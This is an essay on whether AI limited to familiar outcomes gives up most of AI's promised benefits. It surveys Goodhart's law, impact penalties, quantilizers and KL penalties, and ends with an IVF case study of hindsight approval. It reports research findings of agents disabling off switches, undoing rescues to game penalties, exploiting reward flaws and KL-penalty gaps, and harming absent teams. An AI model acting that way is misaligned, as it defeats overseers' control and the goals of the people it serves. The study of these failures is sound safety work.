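# Whether the great benefits promised from AI require a world unlike any people know

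## What it means to keep AI within familiar outcomes

An outcome-conservative AI avoids outcomes outside familiar conditions, or needs permission to bring them about. Familiar conditions are the range of lives, institutions and environments that people have experienced and can judge with settled values. A city with cleaner air and shorter hospital queues is well inside that range, but a society in which nobody grows old is outside it, and one in which nobody needs to work probably is too. Several lines of research in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, point towards such a restriction. If a system keeps to outcomes people can judge, its makers have fewer chances to be badly wrong.

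However, the restriction means giving up some of the benefit AI could achieve, and people disagree enormously about how much. They hope AI will end most disease, end poverty and make lives much longer, and it isn't obvious how much of that is possible in a world anyone would recognize. The value forgone could be negligible or nearly all of the achievable benefit.

### Goodhart's law

The usual argument for restriction starts from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it strongly. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. Line counts had presumably been roughly related to useful work, but now a programmer could earn more by writing long-winded code, so the count became an even worse guide to productivity.

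Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the effect into four mechanisms. The one relevant to familiar conditions is extremal Goodhart, in which worlds where a measure takes an extreme value may differ from the ordinary worlds where people checked it. For instance, wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule that is exactly right at low altitude fails higher up.

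Even without malice, a powerful AI makes this worse because it searches harder for very high scores, which occur disproportionately where the scoring is wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) work out how small an error can lead to catastrophe. In their simplest model, humans score every possible state of the world from 0 to 1, the AI has its own scores, and the AI passes a safety test if the two sets differ on no more than some fraction of states. If humans regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic AI, meaning one that would drive human value to its lowest point as its power grew, can pass any test that tolerates even one wrong state.

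Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Humans score three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains collide, at 0. An AI that matches the first three scores exactly but gives the fourth 1.0 will crash the trains, because it chooses the setting it scores highest.

Cross and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such an AI could pass the test, but their proof doesn't establish how often real training would produce one. The result is also weaker if people regard many states as perfect, since the AI then has more good states to end up in. And some imperfect measures still work when strongly optimized. Arbital credits Garrabrant with a simple example in which two traits follow a joint bell curve and rise together, so choosing the highest score on one is still the best way to get a lot of the other. But it is hard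 to know whether a given measure is one of these. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which a measure will fail, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization.

### When there is no exact target

The railway example assumes that there is a true table of human values and that the AI's copy has a misprint. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, Charlie Steiner denies that people have any such table. To infer a person's values, someone has to decide which physical system counts as the person, what surroundings to assume, how to draw inferences from that system, how to settle conflicts among the wants they find, and how to extend those wants to situations the person has never met. Steiner claims that no single way of making these choices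 is privileged, and that different choices can give very different values.

It seems fair to reply that the difficulty of finding someone's true values doesn't prove there are none, since the list of choices shows that they are hard to find more clearly than it shows that they don't exist. The distinction matters less to a designer than it might seem, because either way nobody has the true values to check the AI's version against.

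In Steiner's example, an AI has ten models of a person's tastes. Nine rate some strange dish at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. The average is almost 102, far above the rating of any dinner the person has enjoyed, so an AI that maximizes the average will serve the dish. Steiner would have the AI give extra weight to the pessimistic models, which would keep the world in states where the models of us broadly agree. These models are like Newton's mechanics, which works very well until things move at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light.

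Scott Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, reaches a similar conclusion from survey data on happiness. Scandinavia ranks highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin America when they report how much positive emotion they feel, and a set of African countries when they report how meaningful their lives are. Everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, so the word "happiness" is clear enough for such comparisons, and people notice its ambiguity only when they ask who is happiest of all.

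Alexander thinks morality is like this, only more so. He compares it to the San Francisco Bay Area's train lines, several of which share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland. A passenger travelling only that stretch can take any of them. Past West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who think in terms of rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But if each had unlimited power to arrange the universe, they would build worlds that the others find abominable. Alexander adds that individuals are also divided within themselves, because most people want to follow all these moral views at once.

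Alexander concedes that the problem arises only for people who think morality has something to do with our own conception of it. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of what anyone thinks can say that one moral theory is right even in unfamiliar situations, where the theories disagree. That person still has to find out which one, and can learn only from familiar situations, where the theories agree.

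The range of outcomes on which people's values agree also changes over time. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that common views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have shifted within decades, and that AI systems may themselves change the values by which people later judge them. "Settled values" are therefore settled only for now and only among particular people.

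These arguments give a reason to build outcome-conservative AI even if engineers get everything right. Once outcomes became unfamiliar enough, even an AI that copied human judgment perfectly would have no agreed judgment to copy. Various designs try to stop short of that point. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the best few percent of available actions instead of searching for the single best one. Other designs subtract a familiarity penalty, which grows with an outcome's distance from a chosen baseline such as today's world. A commenter under a copy of *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* on the forum LessWrong suggested a more direct method, which is to scale the rival moral views so that their scores match on ordinary cases, then choose the option whose lowest score under any of the views is highest.

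These approaches all have problems. Arbital warns that a strong optimizer may exploit flaws in the definition of "conservative" itself, and that a sufficiently cautious AI might never act. A reader of *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in Steiner's series, raised the most awkward problem, which is that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want AI so that it will invent new things.

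### Four ways to be unfamiliar

An outcome can be strange in how individuals live, how society is arranged, how it is brought about, or how quickly it arrives, and it may be familiar in some of these respects but not others. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contains an example of each kind of strangeness. The essay describes what might happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

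A human lifespan of 150 years would be unfamiliar, because nobody has ever lived to 140. Amodei calls it "on trend", since average life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. But that doubling came mostly from saving children, who then lived to ages that were already familiar.

A society in which most people's work is no longer worth paying for would be unfamiliar, even if people spent their days on things they already do, like swimming or seeing friends. Amodei raises the possibility of AI systems distributing resources to humans based on what the systems judge worth rewarding, and admits that no one has yet envisioned this arrangement well. Fortune (2026) reported that he suggested in a later essay that companies might pay employees long after they had stopped providing economic value in the traditional sense.

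Strange means can lead to an ordinary outcome. Billions of people already live without malaria, and one way to extend that to everyone is a gene drive, an engineered trait that spreads through a wild population and could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. The pace of change is a separate issue. Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, and says in a footnote that this is probably near the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. Even if each change were welcome by itself, all of them together might be bewildering if they came within one decade.

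Any promised benefit needs judging on all four counts, because a restriction based on one can block different things from a restriction based on another. For example, a rule against unfamiliar means would block the gene drive but allow a malaria vaccine, even though both might lead to the same malaria-free village.

### Old ideals or new territory

Amodei's forecast is the best short statement of what people hope for. Nearly all natural infectious disease would be prevented or treated, cancer deaths and cases would fall by 95% or more, Alzheimer's and most genetic disease would be prevented, and the human lifespan would double. People would gain control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. Most mental illness would become curable, and ordinary experience would become richer. Perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within the decade. In a "dream scenario",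 poor economies would also grow by 20% a year, with a second Green Revolution in farming and much cheaper ways to limit climate change. Amodei also hopes for a revival of democracy and fairer courts, but sees no strong reason to think AI favors peace or democracy by itself.

Amodei calls his vision "extremely radical" because almost no one expects it within ten years, but he also finds something "blindingly obvious" about it, as if most attempts to imagine a good world ended up roughly here. He thinks most of it follows from premises such as that children shouldn't die of preventable disease and that everyone's children have an equal claim. On this first position, the main gains from AI fulfill ideals that people have held for centuries and can recognize when they are achieved, so an AI confined to familiar conditions could deliver a large part of what matters. Amodei doesn't propose such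 a restriction, and some of the gains he lists would be hard to fit within it, especially the longer lifespan and the pace of change. Still, people can use the values they hold now to judge a world without cancer or hunger.

The second position is that most value lies in outcomes that our present judgment cannot assess. One reason to take it seriously is Amodei's suggestion that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without the hunt and its rituals, and might have seen a well-fed modern society as devoid of purpose. If they could have vetoed unfamiliar outcomes, they might have rejected nearly everything that came later. If we are as poorly placed to judge the future as they were to judge our society, even a common-sense utopia of abundant, free and happy lives could have only a small fraction of the value that is possible.

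In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner flatly denies that an "indescribable heavenworld" is hidden in the strange states where models of our preferences stop agreeing. Steiner argues that the very notion of a human preference breaks down there, but accepts that avoiding large effects could be "a heavy cost" for anyone with ambitions on the scale of the galaxy. The disagreement depends on whether something can be good for people who can't yet see that it is. Believers in independent moral facts can say that it can. So can those who trust the approval of people who have lived with a change, though people can come to approve of bad changes too.

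A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Let s be the share of achievable value that the restricted AI delivers if all goes well, and r1 its risk of catastrophe. The unrestricted AI delivers all of the achievable value if it avoids catastrophe, and its risk is r2. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the restricted system has an expected value of s(1 − r1) and the unrestricted one 1 − r2, so restriction wins when

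s(1 − r1) > 1 − r2, which is the same as s > (1 − r2) / (1 − r1).

With risks of 1% for the restricted AI and 25% for the unrestricted one, the right-hand side is 0.75 / 0.99, or about 76%. The restricted AI is the better bet if it delivers more than that share of the achievable value. These risks are illustrative, and the break-even share is sensitive to them. It rises to about 96% if the unrestricted risk is only 5%, and falls to about 51% if that risk is 50%.

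If the first position is right, s might be 0.9, and restriction is clearly the better choice at a risk of 25%. If the second is right, s might be 0.01, and restriction is better only if the unrestricted system has more than a 99% chance of ending in catastrophe. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, so arguments about whether it is 10% or 40% hardly affect the decision for someone who believes the second position.

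The formula also assumes that losses from both catastrophe and restriction are permanent. If the world could recover half of the achievable value after a catastrophe, the break-even share in the 1% and 25% case would rise from 76% to about 88%, because recklessness would do less damage. If the restricted world could later gain the value it had first given up, s would be higher than it initially appeared. The case for deferring radical change rests on that possibility.

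## Measuring how far an outcome lies from familiar conditions

The break-even calculation assumes that engineers can build an AI that stays within familiar conditions. To do this with a familiarity penalty, they need a number for how far each outcome lies from the baseline. The closest candidates are impact measures, which researchers designed for the narrower purpose of stopping an AI from damaging things its instructions don't mention. For example, a robot told to carry a box across a room shouldn't break a vase on the way, even if nobody mentioned the vase.

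### Changes in the world

Suppose an AI has the goal of curing a person's cancer. As Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out, killing the patient and destroying every cell in the body would achieve it. Designers could add "and don't kill anyone", but then they would have to add everything else they care about too. Armstrong and Levinstein would instead have the AI maximize

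U = u − μR

where u is its score on the goal, R is its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts.

To measure an AI's impact, R, Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world with millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI would forecast them all twice, once assuming it was switched on and once assuming it wasn't. R is the largest difference between the two forecasts in the probability of any combination of values. No single variable matters much, but they hope an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. The measure uses forecasts because small acts can have big effects that nobody could foresee. If an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and that voter then swings a close election, Armstrong and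 Levinstein don't want to count the result as the AI's impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that μ is hard to choose. If it is very high, the AI does nothing. Engineers could lower it gradually, but the AI might do nothing for a million steps and then, on the next, skip useful behavior and become dangerous. There may not even be a useful range, since news of an AI's achievement could itself affect economic policy or later AI research. So Armstrong and Levinstein look for deliberate loopholes. In one, two AIs each supply one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each is designed to consider only the case in which the other is off and the laser misses anyway, so it can give the correct coordinate without expecting to change anything.

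### Lost options and other goals

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure what the AI has made harder to reach. Their distance is

d = average over all states x of max(reach(baseline, x) − reach(now, x), 0)

where reach(now, x) is 1 if the world is already in state x, falls as x takes longer to get to, and is 0 if the AI can never get there. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count. Breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one, whereas a cruder measure, which asked only whether the AI could get back to the baseline, gave both the maximum penalty. The distance is a price and doesn't forbid anything outright, so an AI can still break eggs if the reward for an omelette is high enough.

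Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the AI some auxiliary goals besides its task and penalize it for changing how well it could pursue them:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = |Q1(s, a) − Q1(s, ∅)| + … + |Qn(s, a) − Qn(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. R is the reward for the task, and R′ is the reward the AI actually tries to maximize. Q1(s, a) is the most the AI could go on to earn on the first auxiliary goal if it took action a now, with later rewards counting for less. Each of the n auxiliary goals has its own Q. Scale is usually the sum of the Qs for doing nothing, so that the penalty doesn't depend on the goals' units. λ is the strength of the penalty, and designers should raise it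 if they trust R less.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Spilling paint on a factory floor interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers meant to specify. An AI that keeps its ability to pursue random goals therefore has a good chance of protecting the intended one.

Turner and colleagues' formula penalizes gains as well as losses to discourage an AI from disabling its off switch. An AI that expects someone to shut it down can achieve much more if it disables the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain.

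### The baseline problem

An invented example shows the effect of penalizing gains. A patient's health is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and without treatment the patient will be dead, at 0, in a year. An AI can do nothing, cure the patient, or keep the patient's health at 4. It earns 10 points for a cure and loses 1.5 points for each point by which the patient's health in a year differs from the baseline.

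| What the AI does | Health in a year | Reward | Score against "do nothing" | Score against today's world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Holds the illness steady | 4 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Cures the patient | 9 | 10 | −3.5 | 2.5 |

The AI lets the patient die if the baseline is "do nothing", because the cure counts as 9 points of impact and the death as none. If the baseline is today's world, it cures the patient. At a penalty of 1 per point, it would choose the cure under both baselines. At 3 per point, an AI using today's world as its baseline would hold the illness steady, because the penalty for even an improvement would outweigh the benefit. AUP gives similar results if its auxiliary goals depend on the patient's health.

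Another problem arises if the AI is rewarded for the cure only once but incurs a penalty of 1 per point every year that the patient's health differs from the "do nothing" baseline. The AI then does best by curing the patient, collecting 10 points and undoing the cure.

Krakovna and colleagues produced both kinds of perverse behavior in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. They scored the bad behavior 0 and the best behavior 1, and averaged over 20 runs. In one world, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry person while a robot walked to its goal. Robots with a relative reachability or AUP penalty took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, because eating the sushi would be irreversible. They scored 0, while a robot with no penalty scored 0.8. In another world, the robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. A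 standard version of relative reachability with the "never acted" baseline made the robot rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. It scored 0, compared with 0.98 with no penalty. The penalties caused the bad behavior in both worlds, but in a third, where the robot had to avoid pushing a box into a corner, relative reachability raised the score from 0 to nearly 1.

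A better choice, which AUP also uses, is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The AI is then penalized for a rescue only once, when it makes it, and has no reason to undo it. This "stepwise" baseline fixed the problems in both the sushi world and the vase world, but it has a flaw of its own. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of an AI driving a car. The baseline is a world in which the AI has just stopped driving, so the AI may conclude that the least disruptive choice is to take its hands off the wheel. The baseline also still penalizes the cure, though only once.

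### How well the penalties worked

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, with 30 random auxiliary goals and λ at 0.67. The full version caused none of the five side effects and reached its goal wherever it could do so safely. An ordinary learning agent failed three of the tests by wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its off switch. Changing one design choice was enough to make AUP fail. For example, the version that penalized only losses disabled the off switch, and the version with the "never acted" baseline put the vase back on the belt. The full version had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead, which no AI could do outside a toy environment.

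Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, a harder test, on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. An agent earns points for building patterns or removing red cells, but its reward doesn't depend on what happens to the fragile green patterns nearby. The researchers measure side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have been if the agent had never acted.

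In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents on four SafeLife tasks, mostly for five million steps. They compared attainable utility preservation (AUP) with the same learning method without a penalty. AUP's single auxiliary goal came from a small neural network trained to compress the agent's observations.

| Task | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty |
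|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

These are good results for a method that was never taught what a green cell was. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state did less damage than AUP in the second and third tasks, but in the fourth its agent usually wandered and earned no reward. When Turner and colleagues made the AUP penalty too strong, the AUP agent stopped moving. They also tested the agents on the same levels used for training, so the results don't show how well AUP works on new ones. Turner (2022) summarizes the whole program in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* as offering a way to reduce an agent's impact, but no approach that reliably stops AI from seeking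 power.

### Staying close to known behavior

Another approach measures how far the AI's behavior departs from what people usually do. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by likelihood. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will probably be fine, while someone who searches hard for an extreme apple may end up with the rotten one.

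Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) explains that a quantilizer chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If a human would do something disastrous one time in a million, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% does it at most one time in 10,000. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, says that the same limit applies to expected harm, but that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. This is plausible, because a risk of one in 10,000 on each of 10,000 independent choices gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

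The same limit applies to good surprises. If a human has a one in a billion chance of finding a cure for some disease, the top-1% quantilizer has at most a one in ten million chance. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that a model that simply imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world and just as unlikely to solve quantum chemistry.

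Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the written reward was misleading, using human demonstrations as the base. In video pinball, for instance, a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximized the written reward gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those agents by the true standard. But only the most selective quantilizer, in a task where a one-legged robot had to hop, clearly beat plain imitation of the humans. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. How to train a quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group.

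Developers of language models use a related penalty in practice. They start with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and then train it to earn rewards while subtracting its KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the ideal result of such training, for a penalty of strength 1:

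p(x) = p0(x) × exp(r(x)) / Z

where p0(x) is the base model's probability of answer x, r(x) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores 5 points more than another, training multiplies its relative odds by about 148. An answer that the base model would never give keeps a probability of zero.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this seemingly promising way to keep an AI to the familiar can fail in new situations. The proof considers an ideal base model that learns by watching trusted humans. When something unprecedented happens, the model can't rule out some simple response that the humans would never actually give, so it assigns that response a meaningful probability. An AI in training can then adopt the response while adding little KL divergence, even if the response is catastrophic. More data barely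 helps, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model and found that it exploited this weakness, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. This is close to the worst possible flaw for an outcome-conservative AI, because the penalty is weakest where conditions are least familiar.

KL penalties have a further weakness if the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that an AI can then earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured didn't seem to make such errors, but the researchers warn that future ones might.

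### Where impact measures stand in 2026

General impact measures now tend to be one part of a larger design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an AUP-style term among five ranked values, with the AI's assigned task ranked last. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's comparison with a cautious baseline but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several evaluators, which can be smaller AI models or simple checks. They made the change partly because AUP requires working out the best the AI could do on every auxiliary goal, and partly because it gives no principled way to choose λ. Their method adjusts λ from experience. On coding tasks, their weaker evaluators restrained a stronger agent with hostile aims.

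Other researchers penalize or measure particular harms. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favors for one another, some of which can damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on such damage cut the rate of harm among "trap" favors from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favors overall, down from 77.5% to 70.5%. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions don't mention. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on unwanted changes by language-model agents tests finished systems rather than training them to avoid such changes. This work is useful, but it has moved towards harms that people can already name and away from a general measure of distance from familiar conditions.

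### Impact and unfamiliarity

Two hypothetical outcomes can test whether any of these measures tracks unfamiliarity. In one, an AI brings electric light to every home on Earth. In the other, it develops a cheap daily pill that stops people from grieving for the dead, and nearly everyone takes it. The first is a vast physical change that most people would understand and welcome. The second involves a few milligrams of a drug per person, but it is hard to say what life would be like afterward or whether we should want it.

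Armstrong and Levinstein's variables would probably rank electric light as further from familiar conditions than the pill, which is the wrong order. Electric light would change the brightness of the night, which is one of the variables they suggest, as well as power use and much else. The pill would not affect variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Relative reachability does not clearly distinguish the two, because people can switch off a lamp or stop taking a pill. It would also penalize many ordinary actions that nobody can reverse, such as eating breakfast.

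AUP would penalize electric light because it makes many goals easier to pursue after dark. It might not penalize the pill, which needn't change what the AI itself can achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the more general objection that the options AUP protects are the agent's own. That is a serious gap if the aim is to keep human life recognizable.

Quantilizers and KL penalties come closer to measuring how far an outcome is from familiar conditions, since they start from a record of what people do. But they compare actions, rather than outcomes, with that record, and a long series of everyday actions, such as prescribing and advertising pills, can lead to a very strange outcome.

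The impact measures share a simpler fault. They compare each outcome with a single baseline, but familiar conditions cover a range. In the cure example, both baselines penalized good health, even though billions of people enjoy it. It would make more sense to measure the distance from each outcome to the nearest condition people already know. For the cured patient, that distance is zero. Designers would still have to decide whose experience counts, since poverty, for example, is familiar in some places and not in others.

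A good impact measure might still detect early that an AI was seizing control of the world's resources, because the seizure would disturb many variables and destroy many options. But impact measures are a poor guide to which benefits an outcome-conservative AI should hold back.

### Asking people, or comparing models of them

Surveys would be more direct. Researchers could describe an outcome and ask people whether anyone they know has lived that way, and whether they feel able to judge it. Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. People surveyed today would presumably approve of electric light and hesitate over the pill. People surveyed in 1850 would have found electric light very strange, and for their time they would have been right.

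A powerful AI considers far more plans than anyone could put in a survey, so in practice a model would have to predict people's answers, and Goodhart's law would apply to its predictions. People would also be judging a description of the outcome, possibly one the AI wrote.

The alternative is to check whether different models of human preferences agree, as Steiner proposes. Armstrong and Levinstein had an early version of this idea. They suggest taking a large set of possible human values and checking that switching on the AI makes little expected difference to any of them. But a large difference isn't the same as a disagreement. Suppose three models score each outcome relative to doing nothing:

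| Outcome | The three scores | Largest change | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing the patient | +8, +8, +7 | 8 | 1 |
| Electric light everywhere | +7, +8, +6 | 8 | 2 |
| The pill against grief | +9, +1, −8 | 9 | 17 |

The largest change is similar for all three outcomes, but the gap clearly separates the pill from the other two. Adding up the sizes of the changes, as Overman and Bayati's formula does, would give the pill the smallest penalty, 18 compared with 23 for the cure. Their method avoids this if evaluators score only how worried they are, because the cure worries nobody.

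Agreement therefore seems the most promising of these measures, though it can mislead in both directions. Models that learned from the same records may agree about an outcome nobody has experienced because they share a mistake, and people disagree bitterly about things they know very well, such as eating meat. Familiar conditions require both settled values, for which agreement is evidence, and experience, which a survey can measure. A designer who combined the two measures would still have to choose which models to include, and leaving out the one whose answers oppose the pill would cut the pill's gap from 17 to 8.

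## In vitro fertilization and the test of endorsement in hindsight

Surveys measure endorsement in advance, which is approval of a change by people who have not yet lived with it. Endorsement in hindsight is approval by people who live with its results. If approval is usually higher in hindsight, an AI that waits for approval in advance will hold back things that people would have been glad to have.

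A popular example is in vitro fertilization, or IVF. A doctor takes eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilizes them with sperm in a laboratory dish and places an embryo in her womb. Before the first IVF birth, in 1978, some prominent ethicists thought nobody should do this. IVF has since led to the births of at least 13 million people.

### What the critics feared

In 1971 Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist, published an article calling the planned attempts at IVF unethical experiments on the unborn. The US Congressional Research Service's report *Genetic Engineering* (1972) reprints it. Kass was mainly worried about the child. Researchers had produced mice and rabbits with no gross deformities, but according to Kass they hadn't looked for subtler defects, and nobody had yet managed IVF in monkeys. He argued that even perfect results in monkeys couldn't rule out mental disability in humans.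 Unlike a patient who accepts a risky treatment, a child who doesn't exist yet isn't sick and can't consent. Kass wanted doctors to stop until someone had shown that the procedure was safe. Other researchers replied angrily in a letter, *From Natural Fertilization to Bokanovskikication*. They began by complaining of "Shades of Naziism" and said that such defects had been looked for.

Paul Ramsey, a professor of religion at Princeton, went further, arguing in 1972 that doctors could find out whether IVF damages children only if they were willing to damage some, so no amount of caution would make the first attempt acceptable. *On In Vitro Fertilization* (2021), a summary of his later testimony to a federal ethics board, gives his verdict as "not now, not ever". Ramsey also feared wombs for hire, parents designing their descendants, a deeper national split over abortion and, eventually, babies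 grown entirely in laboratories.

Kass had similar fears about what would follow, and called the research a "giant step" towards laboratory control of human reproduction. In his paper for the same board, which appears in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (Ethics Advisory Board, 1979), he predicted egg donation, surrogate pregnancy, commercial embryo banks and attempts to alter embryos' genes.

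### What the polls found

In 1969 a majority of Americans told the pollster Harris that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", according to *From Yuck to Yippee*, an article in Reason by its science correspondent, Ronald Bailey. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England on July 25, 1978. Less than two weeks later, Gallup found 60% of Americans in favor of the procedure and 27% opposed. In the same poll, 53% said they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and couldn't otherwise have one.

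Harris interviewed 1,501 American women that week and got a more qualified answer. Only 52% approved of IVF, while 24% were against it and the rest were mostly unsure. But 85% thought it should be available to married couples who couldn't otherwise have children. Support fell to 22% for infertile single women and 11% for lesbians or gay men. Most of the women, 63%, wanted IVF prohibited until further testing showed its effect on birth defects, roughly what Kass had asked for.

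Most Americans already approved of IVF in 1978, when the world's only IVF child was less than two weeks old. That is much closer to endorsement in advance than to endorsement in hindsight. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* is therefore right about 1978 when it says that the public was fascinated and approving from the start, and that the common story of a conversion from disgust to acceptance rewrites history. The 1969 poll does suggest earlier hostility, although its question was different, and some people may have thought IVF was against God's will and wanted it anyway.

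Approval of IVF later grew. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. In May 2024, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it wrong, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*. Some of the American rise may have happened without anyone changing their mind. In 1978, 71% of people under 30 favored IVF, compared with 47% of those aged 50 or over, most of whom have since died.

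### Which fears came true

*How many infants have been born with the help of assisted reproductive technology?* (Adamson, Creighton and colleagues, 2025) gives the first consistent worldwide estimate of IVF births. *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) reports that estimate as 10 to 13 million by 2018, and preliminary data bring the total to between 13 and 17 million by 2024. In Australia, one baby in 16 is now born through IVF.

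The disaster that Kass and Ramsey most feared, a generation of badly damaged children, did not happen. However, the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *2007 Paul Ramsey Award Winner* (2007) says research has shown significant risks to IVF children. The center advocates for Ramsey's side, but the claim is partly right. Clinics used to transfer several embryos at once to improve the odds of a pregnancy, so twins and triplets, who are much more likely to be premature, were very common. Better freezing of embryos largely fixed this. More than 93% of Australian cycles now use a single embryo, and fewer than 3% of births are multiple.

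The critics' social predictions were much more accurate. Egg donation, paid surrogacy, frozen embryos and genetic screening are routine in many countries. Single women and same-sex couples account for about 17% of IVF cycles in Australia, a use that few American women supported in 1978. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies and was widely condemned. Two of the feared steps, human cloning and growing a baby to term outside the womb, haven't happened as far as anyone knows.

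So the critics foresaw much of what IVF would lead to, and most people turned out not to mind very much, though some still do. According to Santa Clara University's *Reproductive Technologies and the Vatican*, the Catholic Church condemned IVF under all circumstances in 1987, and it hasn't changed its view. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 49% accepted destroying frozen embryos and 43% were against it. If embryos count morally, the 82% figure leaves out the embryos that were destroyed, which lost the most.

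### The pill, lobotomy and leaded petrol

Considering IVF alone would make change look too favorable. Three other changes give a fairer picture, since people came to accept one of them and regret the other two.

| Change | What was unfamiliar | Early verdict | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF, 1978 | Conception in a dish | Majority approval in the US, with conditions | Wide approval, but disagreement about embryos |
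| Contraceptive pill, 1960 | Easy, reliable control over pregnancy, and its effects on family and work | Quick uptake, strong religious opposition | Wide approval |
| Lobotomy, 1935 | Cutting into the brain to treat mental illness | A Nobel Prize | Condemnation |
| Leaded petrol, 1923 | Lead in almost everyone's air | Use nearly everywhere | Bans nearly everywhere |

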